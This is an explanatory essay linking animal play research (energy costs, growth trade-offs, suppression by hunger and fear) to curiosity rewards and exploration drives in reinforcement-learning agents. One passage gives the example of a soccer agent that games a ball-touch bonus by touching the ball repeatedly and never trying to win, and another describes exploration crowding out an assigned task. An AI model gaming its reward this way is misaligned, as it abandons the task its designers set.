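# When self-motivated exploration persists or fades in trained AI agents

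## What do play, curiosity and intrinsic reward mean?

Many animals spend time on activities that bring them no food, mate or shelter, such as playing and investigating objects and places they have no present use for. Some artificial agents (computer programs that choose a series of actions in pursuit of a goal) also explore more than their task requires, often because their developers rewarded exploration during training. When developers train an agent on an assigned task, or when time, computing power or other resources run short, this exploration for its own sake may fade, continue harmlessly, or use up effort that the task needed. Biologists have evidence on how such exploration changes in animals, and computer scientists have evidence on how it changes in artificial agents, but few studies combine the two. Each field also uses words such as "curiosity" and "intrinsic" in its own way.

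### How biologists recognise play

Much of what animals do in play comes from serious behaviour. Wrestling resembles fighting and pouncing resembles hunting, so an observer cannot identify play from the movements alone. The animal-behaviour researcher Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, gives five criteria for deciding, and a behaviour has to meet all of them:

1. It is not fully functional where it occurs. Some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
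2. The animal does it voluntarily, or finds it rewarding in itself.
3. It differs in form or timing from the serious version. The animal may exaggerate it, leave off the ending, do it clumsily or do it at too young an age.
4. The animal repeats it, but with variation.
5. The animal starts it when it is fed, healthy and free from serious stress and from strong competing urges such as foraging or escape. Mild stress, including boredom, may encourage it.

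In short, play is voluntary, repeated but varied behaviour that serves no immediate need and occurs when the animal is relaxed.

Ball rolling by bumblebees meets every criterion on the list. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) tagged 45 bees and connected their nest to an arena with unlimited sugar solution and pollen at the far end. A clear path led straight to the food, with nine loose wooden balls on one side and nine balls stuck to the floor on the other. The arena was open for three hours a day over 18 days, and the bees repeatedly left the path to climb onto loose balls and roll them. Rolling brought no food and no mate, and the movements differed from those of feeding or mating. In a further experiment, bees learned to find loose balls in one of two coloured chambers. They later preferred the colour of that chamber, which is evidence that rolling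 was rewarding in itself.

The pacing and rocking of caged zoo animals do not meet the criteria for play, though they resemble it in being repeated and having no obvious function. Stress brings them on, so Galpayage Dona and colleagues use them as an example of what the requirement of a relaxed state excludes. The movements are also rigidly the same each time, which counts against classing them as play.

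The criteria are hard to apply in some cases. Pellis and Pellis (2017), in *Play Behavior*, point out that adults of some species gain immediate benefits from play, and that mild or moderate stress can increase it, so a researcher has to know the species well to judge how much function or stress is too much. Requiring a relaxed state also makes it hard to study how scarcity affects play. If only a relaxed animal can play, then "starving animals do not play" is true by definition, and no field study could contradict it. To test the claim, a researcher has to identify play by the other four criteria, for instance by the form of a chase, and then count it in both fed and hungry animals. Burghardt's own explanation of play, surplus resource theory, needs the same kind of independent count because it holds that play arises when an animal has spare energy, time and safety.

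Exploration means acting in ways whose results the agent does not yet know, to learn about its surroundings. A hungry rat that searches an unfamiliar maze for food explores without playing, and a bee rolling its fiftieth ball may be playing while it learns very little. Exploration of an object usually comes before play with it. Children exploring a new toy have a raised heart rate, are hard to distract and show little pleasure. When they play, their heart rate is slower, they are easily distracted and they look cheerful. Play and exploration do overlap. In *Mammalian play*, Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) say that new or unpredictable things often prompt play, and that play is related to exploration but distinct from it.

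The difference between play and exploration limits what animal research can contribute here. Most of the animal evidence concerns play, while "curiosity" in machine learning nearly always refers to exploration. Both activities use resources and have no immediate benefit.

### Agents, rewards and the weight β

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent takes in an observation and updates its internal state. Its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, then selects what to do next. The environment responds with a new observation, and the agent also collects a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

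return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

The discount factor γ penalizes exploration that delays a reward, even when the reward function includes no penalty for detours. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. A two-step detour to inspect something therefore reduces the reward's value by about 0.02.

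Why would a designer pay for exploration at all? In many tasks the reward is zero almost everywhere, and an agent that never stumbles on the goal has nothing to learn from. One remedy is a bonus that is large when the agent has rarely tried a given action in a given state. Murphy adds such a bonus to the regular reward. Designers commonly attach a weight to it, written β (beta):

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward

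The task reward, also called extrinsic reward, scores the agent on the objective its designers assigned. The curiosity reward, also called intrinsic reward or an exploration bonus, is an extra signal for novelty, surprise, learning or control, depending on the method. When β, the weight on the curiosity reward, is zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone.

Because the return is a sum of rewards, it also splits into a task part and β times a curiosity part. For example, if one policy earns 10 from the task and 2 from curiosity, and another earns 6 from the task and 10 from curiosity, their totals are 10 + 2β and 6 + 10β. These are equal when β is 0.5. Above that value, a correctly working training algorithm favours the second policy, even though it does worse at the assigned task.

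"Intrinsic" can mislead readers from biology. When Galpayage Dona and colleagues call ball rolling intrinsically rewarding, they mean that the activity is its own reward for the bee. In machine learning, the word means only that a formula computes the reward from the agent's experience instead of from success at the task. The designer still chooses the formula and sets β.

### A training signal, a trained drive and a prompt

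People call an agent "curious" for three different reasons. Its developers may have used a curiosity reward in training. The trained agent may have a drive to explore, meaning a lasting tendency to explore even when exploring does not help its task. Or someone may have instructed it to be curious.

A curiosity reward need not leave a drive behind, and the reason lies in where the reward goes. In Murphy's notation the policy chooses an action from the agent's internal state z and its parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that training tunes. The learning algorithm A then revises those parameters:

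action = π(z; θ)

new θ = A(old θ, action, z, reward)

The reward appears in the second line but not the first. It changes the policy during training, and developers can switch it off once training stops. After that, the agent's behaviour depends on what training has encoded in its parameters, which could fall short of a general preference for the unfamiliar in several ways.

A bonus for rarely tried actions shrinks as the agent tries every action more often, so late training may rely almost entirely on task reward and overwrite earlier habits. The policy may also have learned particular places. If an agent always trains in one maze and earns its bonus in the east corridor, its parameters may come to favour turning east, even in a new maze. Training on many mazes makes a general rule such as "go where you have not been" more likely to earn reward. Even then, the agent can follow the rule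 only if its internal state records where it has been. The training software may keep that record to compute the bonus without passing it to the policy.

Conversely, an agent that never received a curiosity reward might acquire a drive to explore because exploring kept leading to task reward in training. The habit could then outlast its usefulness. If an agent keeps learning after release with a curiosity bonus still running, the bonus itself continues to influence it. These are arguments from how training works, and only experiments on trained agents can show how often each case occurs.

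Prompts can make language-model agents explore. These agents are language models that run in a loop with tools and memory so that they can act over many steps. Murphy describes methods that prompt a language model to propose new goals, and Intelligent Go-Explore, in which a language model decides which earlier situations are interesting enough to revisit and what to try there. In such systems the developers have asked for exploration. The model's parameters stay the same, and the exploration may show only that the model follows instructions well. One check is to delete the request and run the agent again. If the agent stops exploring, the prompt was producing the behavior. If it continues under neutral instructions, a trained drive becomes a possible explanation, although few instructions are perfectly neutral, since even telling an agent that it may do whatever it likes is a prompt.

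### Telling a drive from a means to an end

An agent may explore a great deal without having a drive to explore, so the amount of exploration alone doesn't show that it has such a drive. Murphy gives the standard example of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different payout rates. The gambler has to try several machines to find the best one and can then stick to it. This is called instrumental exploration, because the agent explores only when it expects the information to raise its later task reward.

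Exploring for later reward and exploring for its own sake lead to different choices when new information can no longer be used. Imagine a gambler who knows that one machine pays out on 60 per cent of pulls and guesses that an untried one pays out on 50 per cent. With a hundred pulls left, testing the untried machine makes sense, since it gives up a tenth of a payout on average and may reveal a better machine for the other 99. On the final pull, the gambler can't use what they learn, so a player who cares only about winnings picks the familiar machine. A player who reliably picks the untried one is giving up expected winnings just to see what it does.

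The bee experiment follows the same logic. The bees could reach free food along an open path and didn't need to search for it among the balls, so the researchers could rule out foraging as the motive.

With artificial agents, two other explanations need ruling out. First, some agents act at random a fixed share of the time, so they will occasionally pull the untried machine by accident. Adding a third machine that the agent already knows pays 50 per cent tests for this, because random errors should fall equally on both 50 per cent machines, while a drive to explore should favour the untried one. Second, the agent may not have registered that the pull is its last. Repeating the game until its other choices clearly depend on how many pulls remain would help to rule this out.

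### Three outcomes

Exploration shrinks if the agent explores less after further training, or under a tighter budget, than it did before. The comparison must use new surroundings, because any agent will find less to explore in a place it has already searched. Exploration persists if the agent keeps exploring at a similar rate when this no longer helps the task, and its task score does not fall. Exploration crowds out the task if it takes so much time or effort that the task score falls.

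Murphy gives an example of crowding out with a different kind of added reward. A soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it, back off and touch it again, and never try to win. A known safeguard is to give every situation a fixed score and reward the agent only for the change in score (with the later score discounted by γ). Approaching the ball then earns points and backing away loses them, so going back and forth gains nothing. This safeguard usually doesn't cover novelty bonuses, because their size depends on what the agent has already tried.

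The outcome depends on the conditions as well as the agent. Twenty steps of looking around may do no harm if the agent has a thousand steps for its task, but may ruin the attempt if it has only thirty. An observer would record persistence in the first case and crowding out in the second, even though the agent followed the same policy in both.

That dependence on slack makes the comparison with animals attractive, but the comparison is an analogy and needs testing at each step. An animal's budget is energy, time and safety, while an agent's is training steps, computing power and a limited number of actions. Natural selection shaped the animal's tendencies over many generations, whereas a learning algorithm shapes the agent's using a reward that someone specified. A result about hungry monkeys can suggest an experiment on agents with tight budgets, but it cannot predict the outcome.

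Resemblance to humans also distorts observers' judgement. Pellis and Pellis note that young cockroaches spar without the usual outcomes of a fight and that researchers have declined to call this play, though nearly everyone would call it play in puppies. Observers are similarly prone to see curiosity in language-model agents, because these agents write fluently about their own interests. But an agent's report that it was curious is just another output of its policy. Better evidence of a drive to explore would be that the agent still explores when doing so reduces its reward.

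## When do animals play, and what does it cost them?

An agent that explores even when this lowers its reward probably has a drive to explore. Play allows a similar test in animals, because it uses energy and can slow growth or expose the animal to predators. Biologists have measured all three effects, mostly in young animals, which play the most.

### Age, company and safety

Most mammals that play do so more and then less as they age. *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, Llamazares-Martín and Palagi's review of play in sea lions, fur seals and walruses, describes a lopsided bell curve that other mammals share, in which play starts in infancy, peaks in juveniles and disappears in adults. One possible reason is that play may be more rewarding for younger animals. When rats wrestle, their brains release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and reward, and Knowable Magazine reports that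 the surge is stronger in younger animals.

Different kinds of play peak at different ages. Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024), in *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, studied young wild orangutans at Suaq on Sumatra and Tuanan on Borneo. On each of 1,037 days, observers followed one of 31 animals from its morning nest to its evening nest, about 11 hours, and recorded its activity every two minutes. Play with objects (swinging twigs, ripping off leaves and dropping them) increased until about age two and then declined towards ages six to eight. Social play peaked later, at about four to six years at Suaq.

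Social play had a much flatter peak at Tuanan. Orangutans are semi-solitary, and a youngster there spent about 1.2 hours a day near possible playmates other than its mother and older siblings, compared with about 4.5 hours at Suaq (counting each playmate's time separately). So low rates of social play can reflect a lack of company as well as a lack of interest. Males and females spent similar amounts of the day in social play, but when a companion was around, the odds of playing with it were about twice as high for males.

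Kunz and colleagues counted exploratory handling of objects as object play, so the early peak in these orangutan figures may partly reflect infants learning what things are.

Adults of some species also play, including dogs, bonobos and the wild chimpanzees of Kibale in Uganda. Researchers expected the amount of adult play at Kibale to vary with the seasonal food supply, according to Tufts Now (2024). Play is among the first activities to stop when an animal is under stress. Wild octopuses hardly seem to play, though captive ones play readily when given a toy. The neuroscientist Sergio Pellis suggested to Knowable Magazine that wild octopuses are too busy hiding and finding food. They are also hard to watch, so observers may be missing some of their play.

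### What play adds to the energy budget

The most direct energy measurements come from rats. In *The Energetic Costs of Rough-and-Tumble Play in the Juvenile Rat*, Siviy and Atrens (1992) used indirect calorimetry, which measures the gases an animal breathes in and out to calculate how much energy it burns. Young rats burned 66 to 104 per cent more energy during play than at rest, but they calculated that play accounts for only 2 to 3 per cent of a rat's daily energy use.

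Play can double a rat's rate of energy use and still account for little of its daily total, because it takes up so little of the day. An hour of play at twice the resting rate would add about 4 per cent to the energy used in a day of complete rest, and a smaller percentage on a normal day, which also includes feeding and moving around.

In a second experiment, Siviy and Atrens let one group of rats play for an hour a day and gave another group no chance to play. Over three weeks, the rats that played ate 7 per cent more, and the two groups' body weights did not differ significantly, so the extra food apparently made up for the energy used in play. The increase was more than twice the amount estimated from calorimetry, but the two measurements can differ because food intake also reflects any effects of play on the rest of the day, such as how active the rats are afterwards.

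The figure for kittens is somewhat higher. Lee (2015) reports in *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys* that a 1984 study by Martin found play made up at most 9 per cent of their daily energy use, which Lee compares to one chocolate bar a day for a human. When Siviy and Atrens published, researchers had tested three species, and play took less than 10 per cent of daily energy use in each.

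Play can take a much larger share of an animal's time. *The evolutionary case for a little roughhousing* (Dingfelder, 2025) cites a book by Pellis and Pellis for the figure that many young mammals spend up to 20 per cent of the day play-fighting. Kunz and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which unweaned wild orangutans spent 15 to 45 per cent of their time in solitary play. An infant living on its mother's milk can perhaps play that much without going short of food. An animal that has to find its own food loses feeding time when it plays, and measurements of the energy it burns in play don't include that loss.

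### How a small share of energy can slow growth

A young animal has to spend most of its energy on staying alive, and only the rest can go into growth. As an invented example, suppose it takes in 100 units a day and needs 85 to keep warm, digest its food and move around. If play uses 3 of the remaining 15 units, it takes 3 per cent of the daily budget but a fifth of what could have gone into growth. If food runs short and intake drops to 90 while basic needs stay at 85, the same amount of play takes 60 per cent of the 5 units left. The percentage of the daily budget is therefore a poor guide to how much play can take away from growth.

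A growing animal nearly always has another use for spare energy, whereas an artificial agent may have steps that its task doesn't need.

Miller and Byers (1991), in *Energetic Cost of Locomotor Play in Pronghorn Fawns*, estimated how much play reduces growth in the pronghorn, a North American animal resembling an antelope. In the passage that Lee quotes, they projected that a fawn that gave up play and put the saved energy into growth would weigh 7 per cent more than a playing fawn by its twelfth week. But a fawn that stopped playing might drink less milk instead of growing more, much as the rats without play ate less than the players.

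### Growth and play in wild macaques

Testing for a trade-off between growth and play is difficult in the wild because food affects both. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* reports that heavier juveniles played more than light ones, and takes this as support for the idea that young squirrels have to divide their energy between growth and play. But a well-fed juvenile has more energy for both than a hungry one, so growth and play may increase together even if each takes energy from the other. Any study of the trade-off has to compare animals with similar amounts of food.

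Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, took food into account in a study of wild Assamese macaques in Thailand. Berghänel (2016), in *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, sets out the measurements:

- **Growth:** Berghänel calculated the body size of every immature monkey in the group each month from photographs, without having to catch any of them.
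- **Food:** A long-running field project at the site supplied monthly figures for how much natural food was available.
- **Play and skills:** Berghänel recorded the play of 17 young monkeys from birth onwards, and noted when each one first performed each of 38 gross motor skills (skills that use large movements of the body).

After allowing for food availability, the researchers found that the monkeys that put more into locomotor play, such as running and climbing, grew more slowly. Even when food was only moderately short, differences in play statistically accounted for up to 50 per cent of the variance in growth rates among the young monkeys. This figure doesn't measure how much growth a typical monkey lost. Lee describes growth as 30 per cent slower and calls the effect substantial.

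The players also acquired motor skills earlier, but this may have been because agile infants find it easier to play. Berghänel therefore used a time-series analysis, which looks at the order in which changes happen, and concluded that play sped up the learning of skills. Young males played more, learned faster and grew less than young females, and the difference in size lasted until the age at which females mature. When more food was available, males used the extra mainly for play and females mainly for growth.

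Berghänel takes surplus resource theory to say that play uses only the energy left after growth, so that it does negligible harm to a developing animal. The macaque results contradict that version, because the monkeys gave up growth to play. The results fit better with the looser idea that animals play when they have energy to spare after meeting their immediate needs. As that idea predicts, food availability limited the share of time the monkeys spent in locomotor play, although Lee notes that they kept playing through the leaner seasons. For the looser idea to hold, "surplus" has to mean the energy left after survival, and growth has to compete with play for it.

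This result calls for caution because the detailed play records cover 17 animals in one group, and the study was observational. Poor health is an unlikely explanation, since a sick infant would probably both play less and grow less, which would hide a trade-off between play and growth. Stress during the mother's pregnancy is harder to rule out. Berghänel found that young whose mothers had higher levels of stress hormones before the birth grew faster, even after allowing for food and play. If those young also played less for some separate reason, part of the slower growth that seems to come from play would instead reflect differences in stress before birth.

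The rats ate more when they played, whereas the macaques grew less. Food supply may explain the difference, since the rats could eat more to make up for their play and wild macaques often can't. By the same reasoning, Ostner advises parents in innovations-report's *A childhood dilemma* to send children out to play and give them a good dinner afterwards.

### Injury, disease and predators

Play exposes animals to dangers that energy and growth figures don't measure. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi note that cheetah cubs often show signs of pain from mild injuries during play-fighting, and Lee points out that infant chimpanzees have a higher risk of catching infectious diseases from their playmates. Play is also noisy and easy to see, and an animal watching its playmate may fail to notice a predator.

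The best-known figures on deaths during play come from Harcourt's 1991 study of South American fur seals, which Llamazares-Martín and Palagi summarise. Harcourt recorded 102 attacks by South American sea lions on fur seal pups. The sea lions killed 26 pups, about 22 of them (85 per cent) while the pups were playing in tidal pools.

How much play raised the risk depends on how long the pups spent playing in the pools. If they spent 85 per cent of their time playing there, play added no risk. If they spent 10 per cent, an hour of play in the pools was about 50 times as deadly as an hour of anything else. Pups probably spend much of the day resting or waiting for their mothers to return with milk, so playing in the pools was likely much more dangerous than their other activities.

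The pools may account for part of the danger. A pup resting in shallow water at the edge of the sea might be as easy to catch as one playing there. If so, play would be dangerous mainly because it brings pups to the water. If playing pups were also slower to notice a sea lion, they would die more often than resting pups in the same pools.

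## What makes animals play less, and what does not?

Animals usually play less when food is short or danger is near, which makes sense because play uses energy, can slow growth and may expose a young animal to predators. But the drop ranges from a few minutes a day to a complete stop, and some animals play more in these conditions. If play returns quickly once conditions improve, that suggests the urge to play was there all along.

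### Less food and more food

Müller-Schwarze and colleagues (1982) gave white-tailed deer fawns less milk than usual. The fawns played less but did not stop.

An underfed fawn may play less because it has less energy or because looking for other food leaves it less free time. Giving animals extra food doesn't separate these explanations, since a well-fed animal has both more energy and more free time.

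In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002) tested whether food affects how much wild meerkats play. Pups that gained more weight over six weeks, a measure of how much they were eating, also played more. Because healthier pups might both eat more and play more, the researchers then ran a provisioning experiment, giving some animals extra food and comparing them with controls that received none. Pups, subadults and adults that received extra food for four to eight weeks played more than twice as much as the controls.

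Sharpe and colleagues also looked at weight gain over single days to distinguish long-term condition from short-term hunger. Meerkats that had eaten well on a given day did not go on to play more, and a short feeding experiment showed that the effects of satisfying hunger soon passed. The researchers concluded that extra energy contributed to the increase in play, and that the animals were not just filling time they no longer needed for foraging. The daily figures fit that conclusion, because an animal gains free time as soon as it has eaten enough but takes weeks to build up its body. Play followed body condition, although free time may still have helped.

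Severe hunger acts much faster. In *Play and Adversity*, Siviy (2010) describes young rats that hardly played at all after 24 hours without food. After a single 20-minute meal, they immediately played as much as before. The meal probably didn't replace all the energy the rats had used in a day, which suggests that hunger itself was blocking play. Meerkats probably showed no such effect because an ordinary day of poor foraging is much milder than a 24-hour fast.

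Siviy measures play in rats by counting two movements. In a pin, one rat lies on its back with the other on top. In a nape contact, which often starts a bout of play, one rat touches the back of the other's neck with its snout or front paws. An observer can count both movements even in hungry or frightened rats.

The effort needed to get food can affect play, as can the amount of food. Siviy cites a laboratory experiment by Baldwin and Baldwin (1976) in which squirrel monkeys played drastically less when their food became harder to get.

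### Lean seasons in the wild

Food shortage reduces play much less in wild orangutans than it did in the rats. At Suaq and Tuanan, Kunz and colleagues compared young orangutans' play with monthly surveys of how many trees were bearing fruit. Social play fell by at most a few minutes a day when there was less fruit at Tuanan, and did not vary with fruit at Suaq. It never stopped, even during long periods with very little fruit. Solitary play, which takes up far more of an infant's day, did not vary with fruit at either site.

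The difference may arise because fruit never became very scarce at Suaq. In Suaq's poorest month, 3.4 per cent of trees had fruit, compared with 3.7 per cent in a typical month at Tuanan and 0.1 per cent in Tuanan's poorest month. Food may therefore affect social play only when it falls below a certain level. A small effect would also have been harder to detect at Suaq, which had 164 days of observation compared with 873 at Tuanan.

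A shortage of playmates explains part of the drop at Tuanan. Mothers there spend less time with other orangutans when fruit is scarce, so their young have fewer chances to play. But the young also became less likely to play during any given encounter, and they played less with their own mothers, who were always nearby. Kunz and colleagues suggest that mothers may be reluctant to play when they have only poor food. If so, the young may have wanted to play as much as ever, which would fit with their unchanged solitary play. They also had their mothers' milk to protect them from the fruit shortage.

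The effect seems to be stronger in other species. *Play in the domestic cat is enhanced by rationing of the mother* (Bateson, Mendl and Feaver, 1990) cites fieldwork by Phyllis Lee on vervet monkeys and by Magin on hyraxes, which are small plant-eating mammals. In both species, food shortages suppressed play until conditions improved. Kunz and colleagues add that social play varies with the food supply in wild squirrel monkeys and mantled howler monkeys. In all of these field studies, a lean season may also bring bad weather, longer journeys or smaller groups, so the experiments on deer and meerkats give better evidence that food itself is responsible.

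### Elephants with time to spare

*Play in Elephants* (Webber and Lee, 2020) found that captive elephant calves played more than wild ones. The study compared 231 wild calves in Kenya and Sri Lanka with 15 captive calves in Britain, all aged up to about five. Captive calves spent up to 22 per cent of the day playing, compared with about 15 per cent for wild Asian calves and 5 per cent for wild African calves. Webber and Lee had expected wild calves to play more, since having more space and company might encourage play. The African calves played least even though they had the largest and most varied choice of playmates.

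Wild calves have to keep up with their families and find more of their own food as they grow. By the age of two, they spend over half the day feeding. Over those two years, calves that spent more time feeding themselves played less, but time spent suckling was mostly unrelated to play. Captive calves have more time and energy because keepers feed them and they face no predators.

The captive calves' play does not show that they were better off. Webber and Lee suggest that it may have relieved the boredom of an unchanging environment, and all but two of these calves died before age seven. The comparison is also rough, because the captive sample is tiny, the Sri Lankan observations come only from dry seasons, and the Kenyan ones date from the early 1980s.

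How an animal gets its food may affect which activities it gives up to play. In *Compete to Play*, Ballesta, Reymond and colleagues (2014) tracked four laboratory macaques that had regular meals and, in some sessions, a single toy. When a monkey played with the toy more, it tended to rest and move around less, but its foraging and social contact did not clearly change. The researchers take this to suggest that play with objects fills idle time. But social contact across the group fell from 33 to 27 per cent of the monkeys' time when the toy was in the cage, probably because they were competing for it and kept their distance from whoever had it.

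### The smell of a cat

Fear can stop play completely. Siviy describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp placed a small tuft of cat fur in a chamber where young rats usually played, and they stopped playing that day. They did not play there for another three to five days, even though the fur was gone and the chamber was clean. When Siviy repeated the test with a piece of a collar that a cat had worn, play took up to seven days to return. This fear is innate, so rats show it even if nothing has ever hurt them.

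The same thing happens in larger groups. *Defensive Aggregation*, a study of how rats huddle when they smell a predator, reports that cat fur eliminated play and mutual grooming in groups of four during a 50-minute session, while the rats spent much more time huddled together.

Siviy added a small hiding box to the chamber because he suspected that having nowhere to hide was exaggerating the effect, but the rats still stopped playing for seven days. Rats that smelled the cat in one chamber and then went into another began playing much sooner, although they kept poking their heads out of the box to check for danger. Much of the week-long effect therefore seems to come from the rats' memory of where they met the smell. The rats can also play at normal rates while they are still wary.

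Early experience and drugs can help rats start playing again sooner after they smell a cat, but don't prevent them from stopping in the first place. In one of Siviy's experiments, some rats had spent a short time away from their mothers each day during their first two weeks, which usually leads mothers to lick and groom their pups more. These rats stopped playing when they smelled the cat, just as others did, but played normally in the same chamber the next day. Librium, a drug that reduces anxiety, made no difference to play while the smell was present, but rats given it started playing again sooner in a different chamber.

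Bright light suppresses play for a much shorter time. When Siviy switched on a bright light 100 seconds into a test, the rats, which are mainly active at night, stopped playing almost at once. When he turned it off 100 seconds later, they started again almost immediately.

### Animals that play more under pressure

Bateson and colleagues found that a modest food shortage can increase play. Eight mother cats each raised one litter with unlimited food and another on about 80 per cent of their usual intake, and half of them had the rationed litter first. Rationing lasted from the day after birth until the kittens were 12 weeks old. The rationed kittens played more with objects. At 31 to 42 days, for example, they pawed, patted or bit an object in 10.6 per cent of the observations in which they were not lying still, compared with 5.2 per cent for kittens with unlimited food. Play with other cats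 did not change significantly.

One mother, Dixie, had diarrhoea while nursing the litter that was meant to have unlimited food, and she ate less then than she did on rations. Her kittens from that litter played more with objects than those from her rationed litter. In the other families the rationed kittens played more, so Dixie's result still linked more play to a mother who was eating less.

Bateson and colleagues attribute the increase to early weaning. The less available a mother was for nursing in the first 18 days, the more her kittens played with objects about 50 days later. The correlation was 0.91, but from only eight families. A kitten whose mother nurses less may soon have to feed itself, so it could benefit from playing more while it still can. Earlier experiments support this idea, since kittens played more after researchers gradually separated them from their mothers or gave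 the mothers a drug that interrupted their milk supply.

The rationed kittens searched harder for milk but grew as fast as the others, so they were probably not short of energy themselves. The experiment therefore does not show how hungry kittens behave. Bateson and colleagues expect that severely malnourished kittens would play less. Some of the extra pawing and biting may also have been early hunting, since another study they cite found that kittens weaned early start killing mice at a younger age.

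Stress can also come before an increase in play. In *Peripubertal stress increases play fighting at adolescence*, Papilloud, Guillot de Suduiraut and colleagues (2018) exposed young male rats to fox odor, a small raised platform or both, on seven days over two weeks around puberty. Three days after the last session, they put pairs of unfamiliar rats together for 15 minutes. The stressed rats started play-fighting sooner than unstressed rats and did it for longer.

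The researchers classed 17 of the 30 stressed rats as high players, while the other 13 played about as much as unstressed rats. As adults, the high players made more abnormal attacks than unstressed rats. These attacks were excessively violent, came without warning or targeted vulnerable parts of the body. That comparison included at most ten high players. The result raises the possibility that some of their earlier fighting was not fully playful, even though it used the same movements as play.

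The test took place after the stress had ended, so it does not conflict with the cat experiments. Cordoni and Norscia (2024), in *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play*, review evidence that acute stress suppresses play in rats, while mild or chronic stress leaves it unchanged. They also describe cases where tension and play occur together. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas can play most in the tense period just before people bring their food, perhaps because play helps them avoid fights over it. Play that prevents a fight has an immediate use, so it may not fully meet Burghardt's criteria. More playful adult horses have higher levels of chronic stress, but this is only a correlation.

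### Held back or lost?

Urgent pressures seem to stop play, while less urgent ones only reduce it. A cat's smell, a sudden bright light or a day without food can stop play almost entirely, whereas the underfed fawns and the orangutans in lean months kept playing. But the complete stops in rats were all temporary. Play returned within seconds of the light going off, after one meal, or within about a week of exposure to the cat's smell. The rats had evidently kept the motive to play while something more urgent suppressed it.

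Play can also rebound above its usual level. *Social deprivation and play in rats* (Panksepp and Beatty, 1980) found that young rats played much more after time alone and less after plenty of company. A rebound is stronger evidence of a lasting motive than a return to normal, because it suggests that the urge to play grew while the rats could not play. But the rats had missed all social contact, so some of the increase may reflect a wish for company in general.

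The motive to play does not seem to depend on practice either. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp raised some rats alone from the age of 15 days, about when rats start to play, and others with company. Nine days later, the researchers moved all the rats into separate cages, then tested them in pairs that had been raised the same way. The isolated rats did as much rough-and-tumble play as those raised with company.

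An animal may also want to play but be unable to do it properly. In *Sensory modulation of juvenile play in rats*, Siviy and Panksepp numbed the skin on young rats' backs with a local anaesthetic. Pins fell by 35 to 70 per cent, but the rats invited each other to play nearly as often. Counting only pins would have made the rats seem much less interested in play than they were.

Brain damage is a more plausible way for an animal to lose the motive to play. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp damaged one of two areas of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Pins fell by 33 per cent after damage to one area and by 73 per cent after damage to the other. These figures are close to those for the numbed rats, so they alone cannot show that the urge had gone. A rat that had lost the urge would also make few invitations to play, and would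 not play more when it was fed and safe or after time alone. Ageing may come closer to removing the motive, because play in laboratory rats declines around puberty even though they still have food and safety.

Researchers could try analogous tests on artificial agents. If an agent explores less when it has fewer steps for its task, they could restore the steps without any further training. If the agent then explores again, the shorter budget was only suppressing the behaviour. Training under a short budget, however, changes the agent's parameters, so the agent might keep exploring less even after it has plenty of steps again. The absence of a rebound would mean little, because unless an agent keeps some record of how long it has gone without exploring, it can't build up an urge to explore in the way that rats seem to build up an urge to play.

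## Can evolution keep a costly activity that brings no immediate benefit?

Play puts animals at a disadvantage, yet the urge to play returns after hunger or fear has suppressed it. Natural selection usually removes traits that leave an animal with fewer surviving offspring, so why play persists needs explaining. Either play brings a benefit later in life, or some other process maintains it despite the disadvantage. Biologists have used mathematical models and simulated populations to find out when each could happen.

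### Spare resources, practice and training for accidents

Surplus resource theory holds that play comes from spare energy, time and safety. If so, play needs no benefit to get started, although it may acquire uses later. Burghardt develops the theory in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2006), and Brian Sutton-Smith's foreword to the book describes play as both coming from surplus resources and creating them. In *The practicality of practice*, Mallpress and Špinka (2023) report Burghardt's suggestion that young mammals play so much because their mothers' milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. Burghardt also finds that play is not always beneficial.

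The most common rival explanation, which Karl Groos proposed in the 1890s, is that play is practice for adult skills. A kitten that pounces on leaves would catch more mice later. *Mammalian play* proposes that play trains animals more broadly, preparing them for accidents such as a sudden fall. Animals deliberately give up some control over their movements or put themselves in a weak position, which the review calls self-handicapping, and they learn to recover their balance and stay calm when something goes wrong.

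All of these explanations fit a drop in play when food runs short, but their other predictions differ. If play only uses up spare resources, it should shrink and return with the surplus, and an animal that missed a season of play should be no worse off as an adult. If play is practice, a food shortage leaves less energy for it but doesn't make the skill less useful. An animal should then keep up some play in lean times, especially play that teaches what nothing else does, and missing it should leave the animal less skilled. It might even play more, as the kittens of rationed mothers did, if the shortage forces it to fend for itself sooner. If play is training for accidents, the predictions are similar, except that the training may be more valuable in bad times, when a weak animal is more likely to be harmed by a fall.

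Mallpress and Špinka built a model of the practice explanation that includes hunger and predators. A simulated young mammal divides its free time between foraging, playing and resting until it reaches sexual maturity after 200 steps. Play uses 3 units of energy a step, compared with 2 for foraging and 1 for rest, and brings in no food. It is also worse practice, improving the animal's ability 50 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for foraging. Its only advantage over foraging is safety. A parent supplies food for the first 50 steps, and the animal needs at least 150 units of energy at the end to reproduce.

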